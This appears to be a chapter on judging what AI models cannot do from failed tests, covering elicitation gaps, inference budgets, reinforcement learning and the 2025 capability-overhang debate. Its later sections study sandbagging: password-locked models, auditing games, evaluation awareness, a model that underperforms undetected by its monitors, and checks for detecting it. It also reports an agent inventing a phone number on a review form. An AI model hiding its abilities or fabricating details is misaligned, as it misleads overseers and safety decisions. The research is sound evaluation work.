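Inability arguments depend on models failing tests, and by 2025 the leading models were passing many of them. Early that year, Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the company's stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons of mass destruction. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards, although it had not determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that, because test results had improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons.

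OpenAI changed its wording on cyberattacks in a similar way. It had judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach "High" capability, the level at which extra safeguards apply. *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports the same judgment for the next model. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model reached the threshold, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. Yet Fortune quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Anyone who saw only Altman's post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model reached the threshold, when the classification was a precaution.

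The same month, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's outside review. Sixteen colleagues who use a model in similar ways provide much less evidence than 16 independent trials. In its original review, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

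Saying that a capability cannot be ruled out is a much weaker claim than saying that a model has it. In biology, Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time they came in, more powerful models were available.

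A developer can act on that uncertainty when precautions are cheap. Anthropic added its stricter safeguards at what it considers a reasonable cost, but warns that still stronger ones might be impossible for one company to provide. A developer that needed those stronger safeguards would have a strong commercial reason to accept a weak argument that its model lacks a capability, so outsiders should be readier to ask how many trials it ran and with which setups.

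## Estimating how much more the same model could do

Tests from 2024 show how much the setup can affect a model's score. CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, reported success rates of 5% on one common kind of software flaw and 24% on a more advanced kind. Google's Project Zero then ran the tests with a better scaffold, called Project Naptime, and scored 100% and 76%, so the original 5% had understated what AI could do on the common flaw by a factor of 20.

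Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, discuss this case alongside InterCode-CTF, a collection of "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. The reported success rate was at most 40% until Petrov and Volkov's group, Palisade Research, reached 92% after five weeks' work. They give GPT-4o as the model for both figures, but the paper they cite for the lower one dates from 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4o. A better model may therefore explain part of the rise.

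The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what the same model does with better elicitation. Readers of a published failure have to guess the size of this gap, which depends on which methods the testers left out.

### What each method adds and what it costs

It is hard to compare methods that researchers have tried on different tests, because five extra points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the gains into a common unit. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computing *C*, and an added method then raises its score. Let *C′* be the computing they would have needed to reach the higher score by training alone. Then:

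compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Toolformer, for example, was a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training used about 20 times as much computing. The tools were therefore worth more than a 20-fold increase in training computing. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and most of their figures are minimums of this kind.

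| Method | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on some tests | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Scaffold | An agent that plans, keeps notes and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
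| Choosing among answers | A second model picks the best of 100 | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Further training | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, and teaching a model to use a web browser, at about 0.01%, would cost about $5,000. These figures exclude engineers' wages.

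A high cost per answer matters much less for a demonstration than for a product. If an answer normally costs one cent, picking the best of 100 raises the cost to $2, which anyone can afford once. A company that answers a million questions a day this way would pay $2 million a day.

A compute-equivalent gain of 20 also doesn't make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with translation, while more training tends to help with both. And the gains from different methods can't simply be multiplied together, because nobody had measured how well the methods combine.

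### What developers now build in

The 2023 figures are a poor guide to what a tester could gain today, because developers have since built many of the methods into their models. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps without a special prompt, and developers routinely train models to use tools. A tester shouldn't expect a further gain from adding a method that the model already has.

In coding, the advantage of an elaborate scaffold has shrunk. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares a basic scaffold with the best that outside developers had written for SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. The gap peaked in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. By late 2025 the gap was narrowing. AISI could not tell whether scaffolds had become less useful, the test had become too easy, or developers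 had not yet written good scaffolds for the newest models.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI have strong reason to make their rival agents, Claude Code and Codex, perform well. Yet with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, neither agent outperformed METR's default scaffolds. One scaffold in the comparison, ReAct, is just a loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

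Outside coding, a scaffold can still make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other, adapted to OpenAI's models, also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. At the "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% for about $41,000 with the standard scaffold and 99.9% for about $19,000 with the adapted one.

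By ARC Prize's description, the adapted scaffold only kept Astra from losing its own work, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) seems to give the scaffold too much credit. But anyone who saw only the standard result would have badly underestimated the model, and they couldn't have discovered this from the cost of the test, because the standard result cost twice as much as the better one.

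The hours developers spend on an agent are not a reliable guide either. Petrov and Volkov describe a hacking contest in March 2025 in which one entrant had spent 17 hours designing an AI agent and another team had spent about 500. Both agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and Palisade's lightly adapted version of Claude Code did too. In a second contest that month, Palisade's version solved only 5 of 62 challenges, while the 500-hour agent solved 20. About two-thirds of the challenges in the second contest involved other machines, and Palisade had not designed its scaffold to connect to them.

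In these examples the gap was large when the scaffold lacked something the task needed, such as memory or a network connection, and small when both scaffolds had the basics. Someone judging a published failure can learn more by checking the logs for a missing piece like this than by asking how long the researchers worked.

### More computing for each task

Letting the model work for longer is usually the most expensive method. Testers measure the length of the work in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and most tests stop the model after a fixed number of them.

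AISI and the security company Irregular raised that limit in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only with budgets above 10 million. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and at most $60, so price alone can't explain why testers had set lower limits. With older models, extra tokens had seldom changed the results.

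AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds roughly 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the same gain after that another 100 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested larger budgets in other fields, running six models from Anthropic and OpenAI with one simple scaffold throughout.

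| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
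| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the tests' limits were already generous. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where a 600-fold increase achieved almost nothing. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra computing helps when a model can search, check its work and revise it. They warn that another scaffold might still do better on HealthBench. Their FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

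The scoring was generous because a model could submit many answers to one problem, and a single correct one counted as success even if the model later abandoned it. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it didn't. Gains from such feedback are available only where something can check the answers, as with a program's tests or a formal proof.

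The same money can instead buy several short attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed budget among ten attempts, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose by only 3 points on average, and three of the newer models did worse with short attempts than with one long one. Hard problems may need more uninterrupted work than a tenth of the budget allows.

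A low token limit reduces performance most on long tasks. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's task. AISI has checked this only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks vary a lot. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a paper reports that a model failed such a task with a limit of 2 million tokens, *s* was close to zero and the failure should hardly change anyone's estimate.

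### Whether training adds ability or reveals it

Reinforcement learning is post-training on graded attempts, the kind that AI companies buy practice environments for. If a model succeeds only after such training, it may have had the ability all along, or the training may have created it. This matters for estimating how much more the model could do, because if training only brings out existing abilities, testers can find the limit cheaply by asking the model the same question hundreds of times before reinforcement learning.

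*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles. It measured the share of problems that each model solved at least once in *k* attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

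For example, suppose the original model solves problem A on 5% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model stops trying the unusual approach that B needs. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

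Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rarest successes. On 24 of 25 hard school-level problems, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models more reliable but did not enable them to solve new problems. Training on a stronger model's answers did add new ability, so some of what Alpaca could do may have come from the OpenAI model that wrote its examples rather than from LLaMA.

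*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary reinforcement learning can't help with problems a model always fails, because the model learns nothing from them.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) found a way round this in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions before. A small model, Qwen3-4B, failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions didn't help. Sun and colleagues instead began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, and switched to the all-or-nothing reward once the model occasionally produced a full solution. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved every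 puzzle in the test set.

This is good evidence against a general rule that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it could already do, but it doesn't quite prove that the original model lacked the ability. By the rule of three, 128 failures on a puzzle are compatible with a success rate of about 2%, and even 12,800 failures across the 100 test puzzles are compatible with 0.02% if all were equally hard. Training used 768 attempts per step, or about 350,000 over those 450 steps, enough to find very rare successes. For practical purposes, the original model couldn't solve the puzzles with 128 attempts at each, while the trained model could with one.

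Later experiments looked at what a model must already know before training can extend its abilities. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught models to combine two skills if they already had each one. The untrained versions did not catch up even with 512 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), however, models that knew only the separate steps did not improve, while models that had seen some two-part problems learned to solve longer chains. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks, but practising combined tasks improved both. According to *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning can carry a model's skills over to an unfamiliar setting only if the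 model had at least a little exposure to that setting during pre-training.

Most of this work used small models and artificial puzzles, so it may not describe the largest models well. It does suggest a cheap test, which is to check whether a model that fails a task can do each of its parts. If it can, and sometimes manages two together, training on the whole task has a good chance of working, so the failure is weak evidence of a limit. If it can't do the parts, a sponsor should expect less from the same training.

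### Ability that nobody knows how to ask for

Post-training usually depends on people to write or grade the examples, which is a problem when the model is better at the task than they are. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) studied one such task, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators got 60% right. A pre-trained model got about 80% right with suitable elicitation, but neither prompting it with the annotators' labels nor ordinary commercial post-training produced that accuracy.

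Wen and colleagues' method uses no human labels. It starts with random labels for a few examples, then has the model label more examples and revise earlier labels. It searches for a set of labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can each predict easily from the rest. The model then trains on these labels. On the blog posts, this worked as well as training on the true labels.

The method can find only concepts the model already treats as natural. When Wen and colleagues secretly defined the better of two poems as the one mentioning the sun, the method did no better than chance. The human figure also comes from only 100 test examples, so the annotators' true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. Still, a test that relied on human labels or a commercial chatbot would have missed an ability the model had. Nobody would have noticed, because the result would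 have looked normal for a person.

### Average and best-case performance

A benchmark measures a model's average performance over many tasks, so its designers have to keep each attempt cheap. But one good attempt may be enough to learn whether a task is feasible at all. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) recommends tests for this purpose in which an agent gets one long, realistic task and researchers read the logs closely instead of computing a score. In these open-world evaluations, researchers may also help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a website's check for bots.

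Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable piece of human help, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form. The attempt cost about $1,000, but only $25 of that went to development. The agent spent the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, so the total was about 40 times the price of the capability.

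Anthropic spent about $20,000 on a harder project, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Repeating it 100 times to measure an average would cost about $2 million. Benchmarks seldom include such tasks for this reason, so a low benchmark score is weak evidence that no agent could complete one.

A single success has the opposite weakness, since it can't show how often the agent would succeed. An agent that completes a project on its only attempt could have a true success rate of 90% or 10%. Helpers may also contribute more than they realise, so Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to record every intervention and, where they can afford it, to report the success rate for a given budget. In the formula, *s* should reflect the best-case figure, because a demonstration needs only one success.

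### The 2025 dispute over capability overhang

In 2025, researchers argued online about how much more existing models could do than anyone had shown. One of them, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, thought they could do much more and that safety policies ignored this. When GPT-3 came out, nobody knew most of what people later got it to do. The researcher thought the same thing was probably happening again, because companies were racing to build the next model instead of exploring the last one. If so, a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability could come too late, because better elicitation might already take the model well past that level.

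Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. He argued that reinforcement learning had brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach, at least on the kinds of task developers trained for. Models might still be underperforming on messy work such as running a shop, but Greenblatt thought their performance on heavily trained tasks was a rough upper limit on how well they could do such work. He added that spending as much on inference as on a person's wages, or more, might achieve what ordinary use of new models would offer 6 to 12 months later.

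AISI's later measurements provide a check on that last estimate. They track the time horizon, which here is the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. At the lower budget, the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, so this sevenfold rise (2.8 doublings) equals about 13 months of progress. AISI also found that recent progress looks about 60% faster when every model gets 50 million tokens. At that pace, the same gain equals about 8 months of progress.

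Greenblatt's range was therefore about right for hacking, but the cost estimate was too high. AISI's earlier runs at 50 million tokens cost $10 on average, far less than an expert would charge for 14 hours. In software repair, where McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain beyond the usual limit, the same extra spending might buy much less than six months.

The argument about an upper limit is harder to check. One participant objected that a rough bound can't rule out abilities nobody has thought of. A harmless example is guessing an author's sex from a blog post, and success at coding doesn't show how well a model can do that. Greenblatt also conceded that a serious effort might get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models. On the other side, a sceptic asked for a useful task that current models could do with better elicitation, and got only a list of methods. In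 the sceptic's experience, models failed on unfamiliar code because they reasoned badly, which no scaffold would fix.

Another participant asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones if people used them as well as possible. Researchers could test this by giving a competent team an 18-month-old model, today's methods and a fixed budget, then comparing the result on new private tasks with a current model under ordinary elicitation. If the old model caught up, the overhang was at least 18 months. If it made up only six months of the gap, Greenblatt's view would look better. The tasks should include shopkeeping or office work as well as coding, because developers have trained models less for those jobs and the two sides disagree most about them.

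## Allowing for deliberate underperformance

Better tools and bigger budgets reveal what a model can do only if the model does its best. A model can deliberately score below its ability but not above it. A success is therefore stronger evidence that a model can do a task than a failure is that it can't, provided the testers have checked that the model didn't find the answer somewhere instead of working it out.

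In *Capability Inversion*, Gans (2025) builds on this asymmetry in a formal analysis of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. A machine can pretend to be bad at arithmetic, but to be convincing it has to know how bad people are at it. If it greatly overestimates human ability in even one subject, it will do suspiciously well there, and an optimally designed test will catch it. A model that hides an ability from testers has a similar problem, because it has to make the mistakes a model without that ability would make.

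### Who gains from a low score

A model may underperform because someone told it to. In *AI Sandbagging*, researchers instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and the models did so while keeping up their scores on harmless tests. A model might also underperform without instructions if it recognises a test and has some reason to avoid a high score. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models underperformed more when the prompt made them more aware of being tested, except in programming, where they wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code. If other models behave the same way, missing demonstrations in programming need less allowance for deliberate underperformance than most.

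Developers can also lower a model's scores, sometimes openly. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. Anthropic published both scores, so readers could see the difference. Readers had less information in July, when users complained that Fable 5 had got worse. An outside tester found that a filter was passing the hardest tasks to a weaker model.

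Some limits are harder to notice. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model. A passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes limits on the model's effectiveness at developing frontier language models, and says these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Two days after publication, the card carried a note that this passage had described the initial version of the limits. An outsider who tested Fable 5 on such work under that version could have recorded a low score without knowing that Anthropic's limits had caused it.

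A developer may also test half-heartedly when a high score would be expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity involved encrypting stored copies of the model, restricting access to them and pausing internal work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI also began monitoring all outside use in which the model operates tools, which takes a lot of computing. A lower rating would have avoided much of this expense. OpenAI published the high rating anyway, so developers don't always act on this incentive, although the rating also showed customers how capable the model was.

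A missing demonstration is better evidence of inability in accounting than in weapons work, even if a company reports equally careful tests of both. The company loses sales if it reports that its model can't keep a firm's accounts, so readers can assume that it tried hard to get a better result. Reporting that the model can't help build a weapon saves it money on safeguards, which gives readers reason to ask how hard it tried.

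### Recovering abilities that researchers have hidden

Sandbagging is hard to measure in an ordinary model because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, testers may not know what the model could have scored. Researchers have avoided this problem by hiding a model's ability themselves and then trying to recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They could measure a model's true ability by supplying the password. They then tried to restore that ability without the password by fine-tuning the model on correct answers.

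On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject often restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

Recovery fell short in several cases. When models had to explain what was wrong with code, fine-tuning on good explanations never brought them up to their full ability. When the examples came from a weaker model and were often wrong, performance stayed below the true level however many examples Greenblatt and colleagues used. They also tried reinforcement learning without worked examples. This worked well in programming, where the locked model still solved some problems, but poorly in mathematics, where it seldom did. It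 failed completely with a model that produced random text.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI and two other organisations, describes a version of the exercise made harder by adding honest models. One team prepared five models, and another had to say which were underperforming. The two underperforming models were Cedar, which did badly on most tests, and Oak, which did badly only on hacking puzzles. The investigators had 160 hours of work to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

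The investigators judged one model correctly out of five. They caught Oak but were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. They were also 95% sure that Yew was underperforming, when it was a small, honest model that the other team had padded with layers that did nothing. Yew looked suspicious because they expected more from a model of its apparent size.

The investigators then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. They fine-tuned Cedar on one correct solution from a test, and its score rose above the level it reached with its password. That exposed Cedar, but they still judged only two models correctly. This was partly because they ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles and had come to doubt their earlier suspicion of it. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on those puzzles by about 35 points.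 The password raised it by only 13, so the training would have exaggerated how much Oak was hiding. Training also improved some honest models, one by 10 points on a science test.

Fine-tuning on one example recovered the hidden ability in both models, but two successes out of two are compatible with a true success rate as low as 22%. Both models also came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked with a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons. Training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing, and training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not Oak.

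The method that worked best needs a correct solution to the task. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding its skill at hacking can write a solution or take one from another model, but nobody can supply a correct reading of the Indus script. Where people can at least check answers, as with a formal proof, reinforcement learning may still work if the model sometimes succeeds. If people can neither write a correct answer nor recognise one, as with some tasks that no one has ever done, these experiments give little reason to expect that testers could bring out a hidden ability.

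### Evidence from models in use

All those models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. For models that nobody has trained or told to hold back, most of the evidence from 2026 shows no deliberate underperformance. Anthropic reported in July that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no sandbagging. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a check of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities, 500 in biology and chemistry and 300 in cybersecurity. A second model scored each transcript out of 10 for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1.

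With no visible case in 800 transcripts, the rule of three puts the rate of visible cases below about 0.4%, provided the grader recognises them, which it may not. Taylor and colleagues' investigators also read transcripts, with automated help, and found nothing suspicious in Cedar's. OpenAI reports that when testers instruct Astra to underperform, it can do so undetected by its monitors. The check on Mythos is therefore good evidence against clumsy sandbagging but weak evidence against skilful sandbagging.

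Models are also noticing tests more often. OpenAI replayed about 54,000 internal coding tasks with Astra and with its previous model. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigators found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Both companies were studying behaviour rather than ability, and cheema complains that Anthropic didn't report how the awareness changed what the model did. A model that recognises a test might try harder instead of underperforming.

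*Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, says there is growing evidence of sandbagging in existing models. But Taylor and colleagues note that much of the evidence that models scheme for strategic reasons comes from scenarios researchers designed to provoke it. Such scenarios show that a model can hold back under some conditions, but not how often those conditions arise in an ordinary test.

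### How much it changes the estimate

Deliberate underperformance lowers *s* in the formula. Suppose a competent attempt would succeed 80% of the time with a model that does its best, and let *h* be the chance that the model or its developer holds back enough to make the attempt fail. Then *s* = 0.8 × (1 − *h*). The table applies this to the earlier commercial task, where *a* and *p* are both 0.9 and the probability of feasibility starts at 50%.

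| Chance of holding back (*h*) | Chance of success (*s*) | Feasibility after an absence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 26% |
| 10% | 0.72 | 29% |
| 25% | 0.60 | 34% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 40% |

An *h* of 50% would be hard to defend for a commercial task, because developers want high scores on those tasks and nothing in the system cards suggests that models deliberately underperform anywhere near that often. If *h* is 10%, which is more plausible, the missing demonstration is nearly as strong evidence as before.

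Sandbagging also makes little difference when successes would probably stay secret. For an attack on encryption, with *p* at 0.1, lowering *s* from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the probability that the attack is feasible only from 48% to 49%.

Deliberate underperformance matters most when a developer publishes the results of its own tests for dangerous abilities. Readers then know that the developer made an attempt and reported the outcome, so *a* and *p* are both 1. A reported failure lowers a 50% probability that the model has the ability to 17% if *s* is 0.8, but only to 38% if *s* is 0.4. A regulator might waive safeguards at 17% but require them at 38%.

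If the model deliberately underperforms every time, results from other developers' models are more useful than repeated runs of the same model, especially if some of those other models are open and outsiders can fine-tune them.

### Distinguishing it from poor elicitation

Sceptics can reasonably answer that most low scores have a more ordinary explanation than deliberate underperformance. For example, a better scaffold was enough to explain Project Naptime's gains. Taylor and colleagues' investigators found that even irrelevant prompts, such as Bible verses, could improve an honest model's score.

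Suppose 2% of disappointing scores come from sandbagging. Suppose also that one worked example always raises a sandbagging model's score by at least ten points, and does the same for one honest model in five. A tester who sees such a rise should put the chance of sandbagging at only about 9%.

Someone who only wants to know whether the task is feasible often doesn't need to know why the model underperformed. If a model can solve new problems after seeing one worked example of the same kind that doesn't give away the answers, little effort was needed to bring out the ability, whatever the cause of the earlier failures. The cause does matter to someone deciding whether to believe the model's other scores.

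Refusals are the easiest cause of underperformance to separate. OpenAI counts them as successes when it wants a cautious upper limit on a model's capability, according to a passage quoted in *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. If a model solves 30 of 100 problems, refuses 25 and fails 45, its success rate would be between 30% and 55% if it had refused none.

For the remaining failures, testers can vary what they tell the model about the consequences of its score. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovarik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using game theory to design tests, which means working out what a model that understood its situation would do. A bad scaffold should lower scores about equally whatever the model believes about the consequences, while a strategic model should do worse when a high score would count against it.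 Testers could therefore give the same 200 questions twice, changing only the stated consequences. A gap between 70% correct in one version and 45% in the other would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Equal scores would be less conclusive, since the model might distrust both descriptions and hold back each time.

Multiple-choice tests allow another check, for scores well below chance, which psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who guesses among four options without knowing the answers gets about 50 questions out of 200 right, and will get 30 or fewer less than once in a thousand tries. Anyone who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this check on small language models instructed to underperform, but it didn't work because the models favoured certain answer positions instead of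 avoiding the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed this up by shuffling the options, which shows whether a model is choosing by position or by content. A very low score is therefore good evidence of deliberate underperformance, but a score near chance doesn't rule it out.

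## Checking the estimate against past cases

Earlier cases where nobody had done a task can guide the choice of values for *a*, *s* and *p*. It would help to know how often a neglected task turned out to be feasible once somebody paid for a serious attempt, and how often a task had been feasible all along even though many well-funded people had failed at it.

Histories of technology are a poor source for either rate. Suppose investors neglect 1,000 ideas, 50 of which would work, and somebody eventually tries them all. Historians will write about many of the 50 successes and almost none of the 950 failures, so their readers will think that neglected ideas usually work, when 95% of them don't. Articles about overhyped technology have the opposite bias, because their authors choose examples that still haven't arrived. Any list of past cases also leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet.

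We therefore can't estimate the rates from the five cases below, but we can use them to see which factor was low when a missing demonstration misled people, and whether an outsider could have known it was low.

| Case | When the means existed | When someone showed it | Cost of showing it | Why not earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About 2018 | 2020 | About $15 million | Few funders believed that a bigger model would be so much better |
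| Better arithmetic from step-by-step prompts | Partly by 2020 | 2022 | Almost nothing | Few people had looked for a better prompt |
| World-champion chess on a home computer | 1997, for the hardware | About 2006, on newer hardware | Mostly programmers' time | Programmers had not found good enough methods |
| Public taxi service without drivers | Sensors by about 2005, software much later | 2020 | Billions of dollars | The cars were not reliable enough |
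| Approved drug found by generative AI | A candidate drug by 2021 | Not yet | Clinical trials, often over $100 million in all | Trials take years |

### GPT-3 and the companies that could have built it

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020. It was over 100 times the size of the company's previous language model and could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in the prompt. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, 2020) put its cost at $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so $15 million was less than seven hours of each company's R&D spending.

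The technology was not new either. Google researchers had published the basic design, the transformer, in 2017. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, GPT-3 used an outdated version of it from early 2018 and needed only about twice as much computing as AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, had built AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

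One of Jones's readers asked whether Google might already have trained such a model in secret. Gwern thought it hadn't, because its researchers didn't expect the idea to work. Google Brain, one of the company's two main AI groups, wanted results it could soon use in products. DeepMind, the other, expected to have to invent the parts of a brain-like system one by one. OpenAI had less money than either but was betting that a simple network would keep improving as it grew. Even after GPT-3 came out, the consensus at first was that it was a disappointment, as Gwern recalled two years later in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*.

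Later events fit this explanation. Other groups published similar models about a year after GPT-3, and Meta, which set out to copy it, took about two years. DeepMind changed its mind quickly and trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, at the end of 2020, but announced it only in December 2021. For most of 2021, an outsider could have wrongly concluded from DeepMind's silence that it had nothing comparable.

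In *Are we in an AI overhang*, Jones expected companies to start projects 100 times larger within months, because they could afford even $1 billion. Nine months later none had appeared. In the comments, Jones called the post "shrill" and admitted that the people who controlled the budgets were much harder to convince than expected. Jones had estimated the chance of an attempt from what companies could afford, and had overlooked how few people in them shared Jones's enthusiasm.

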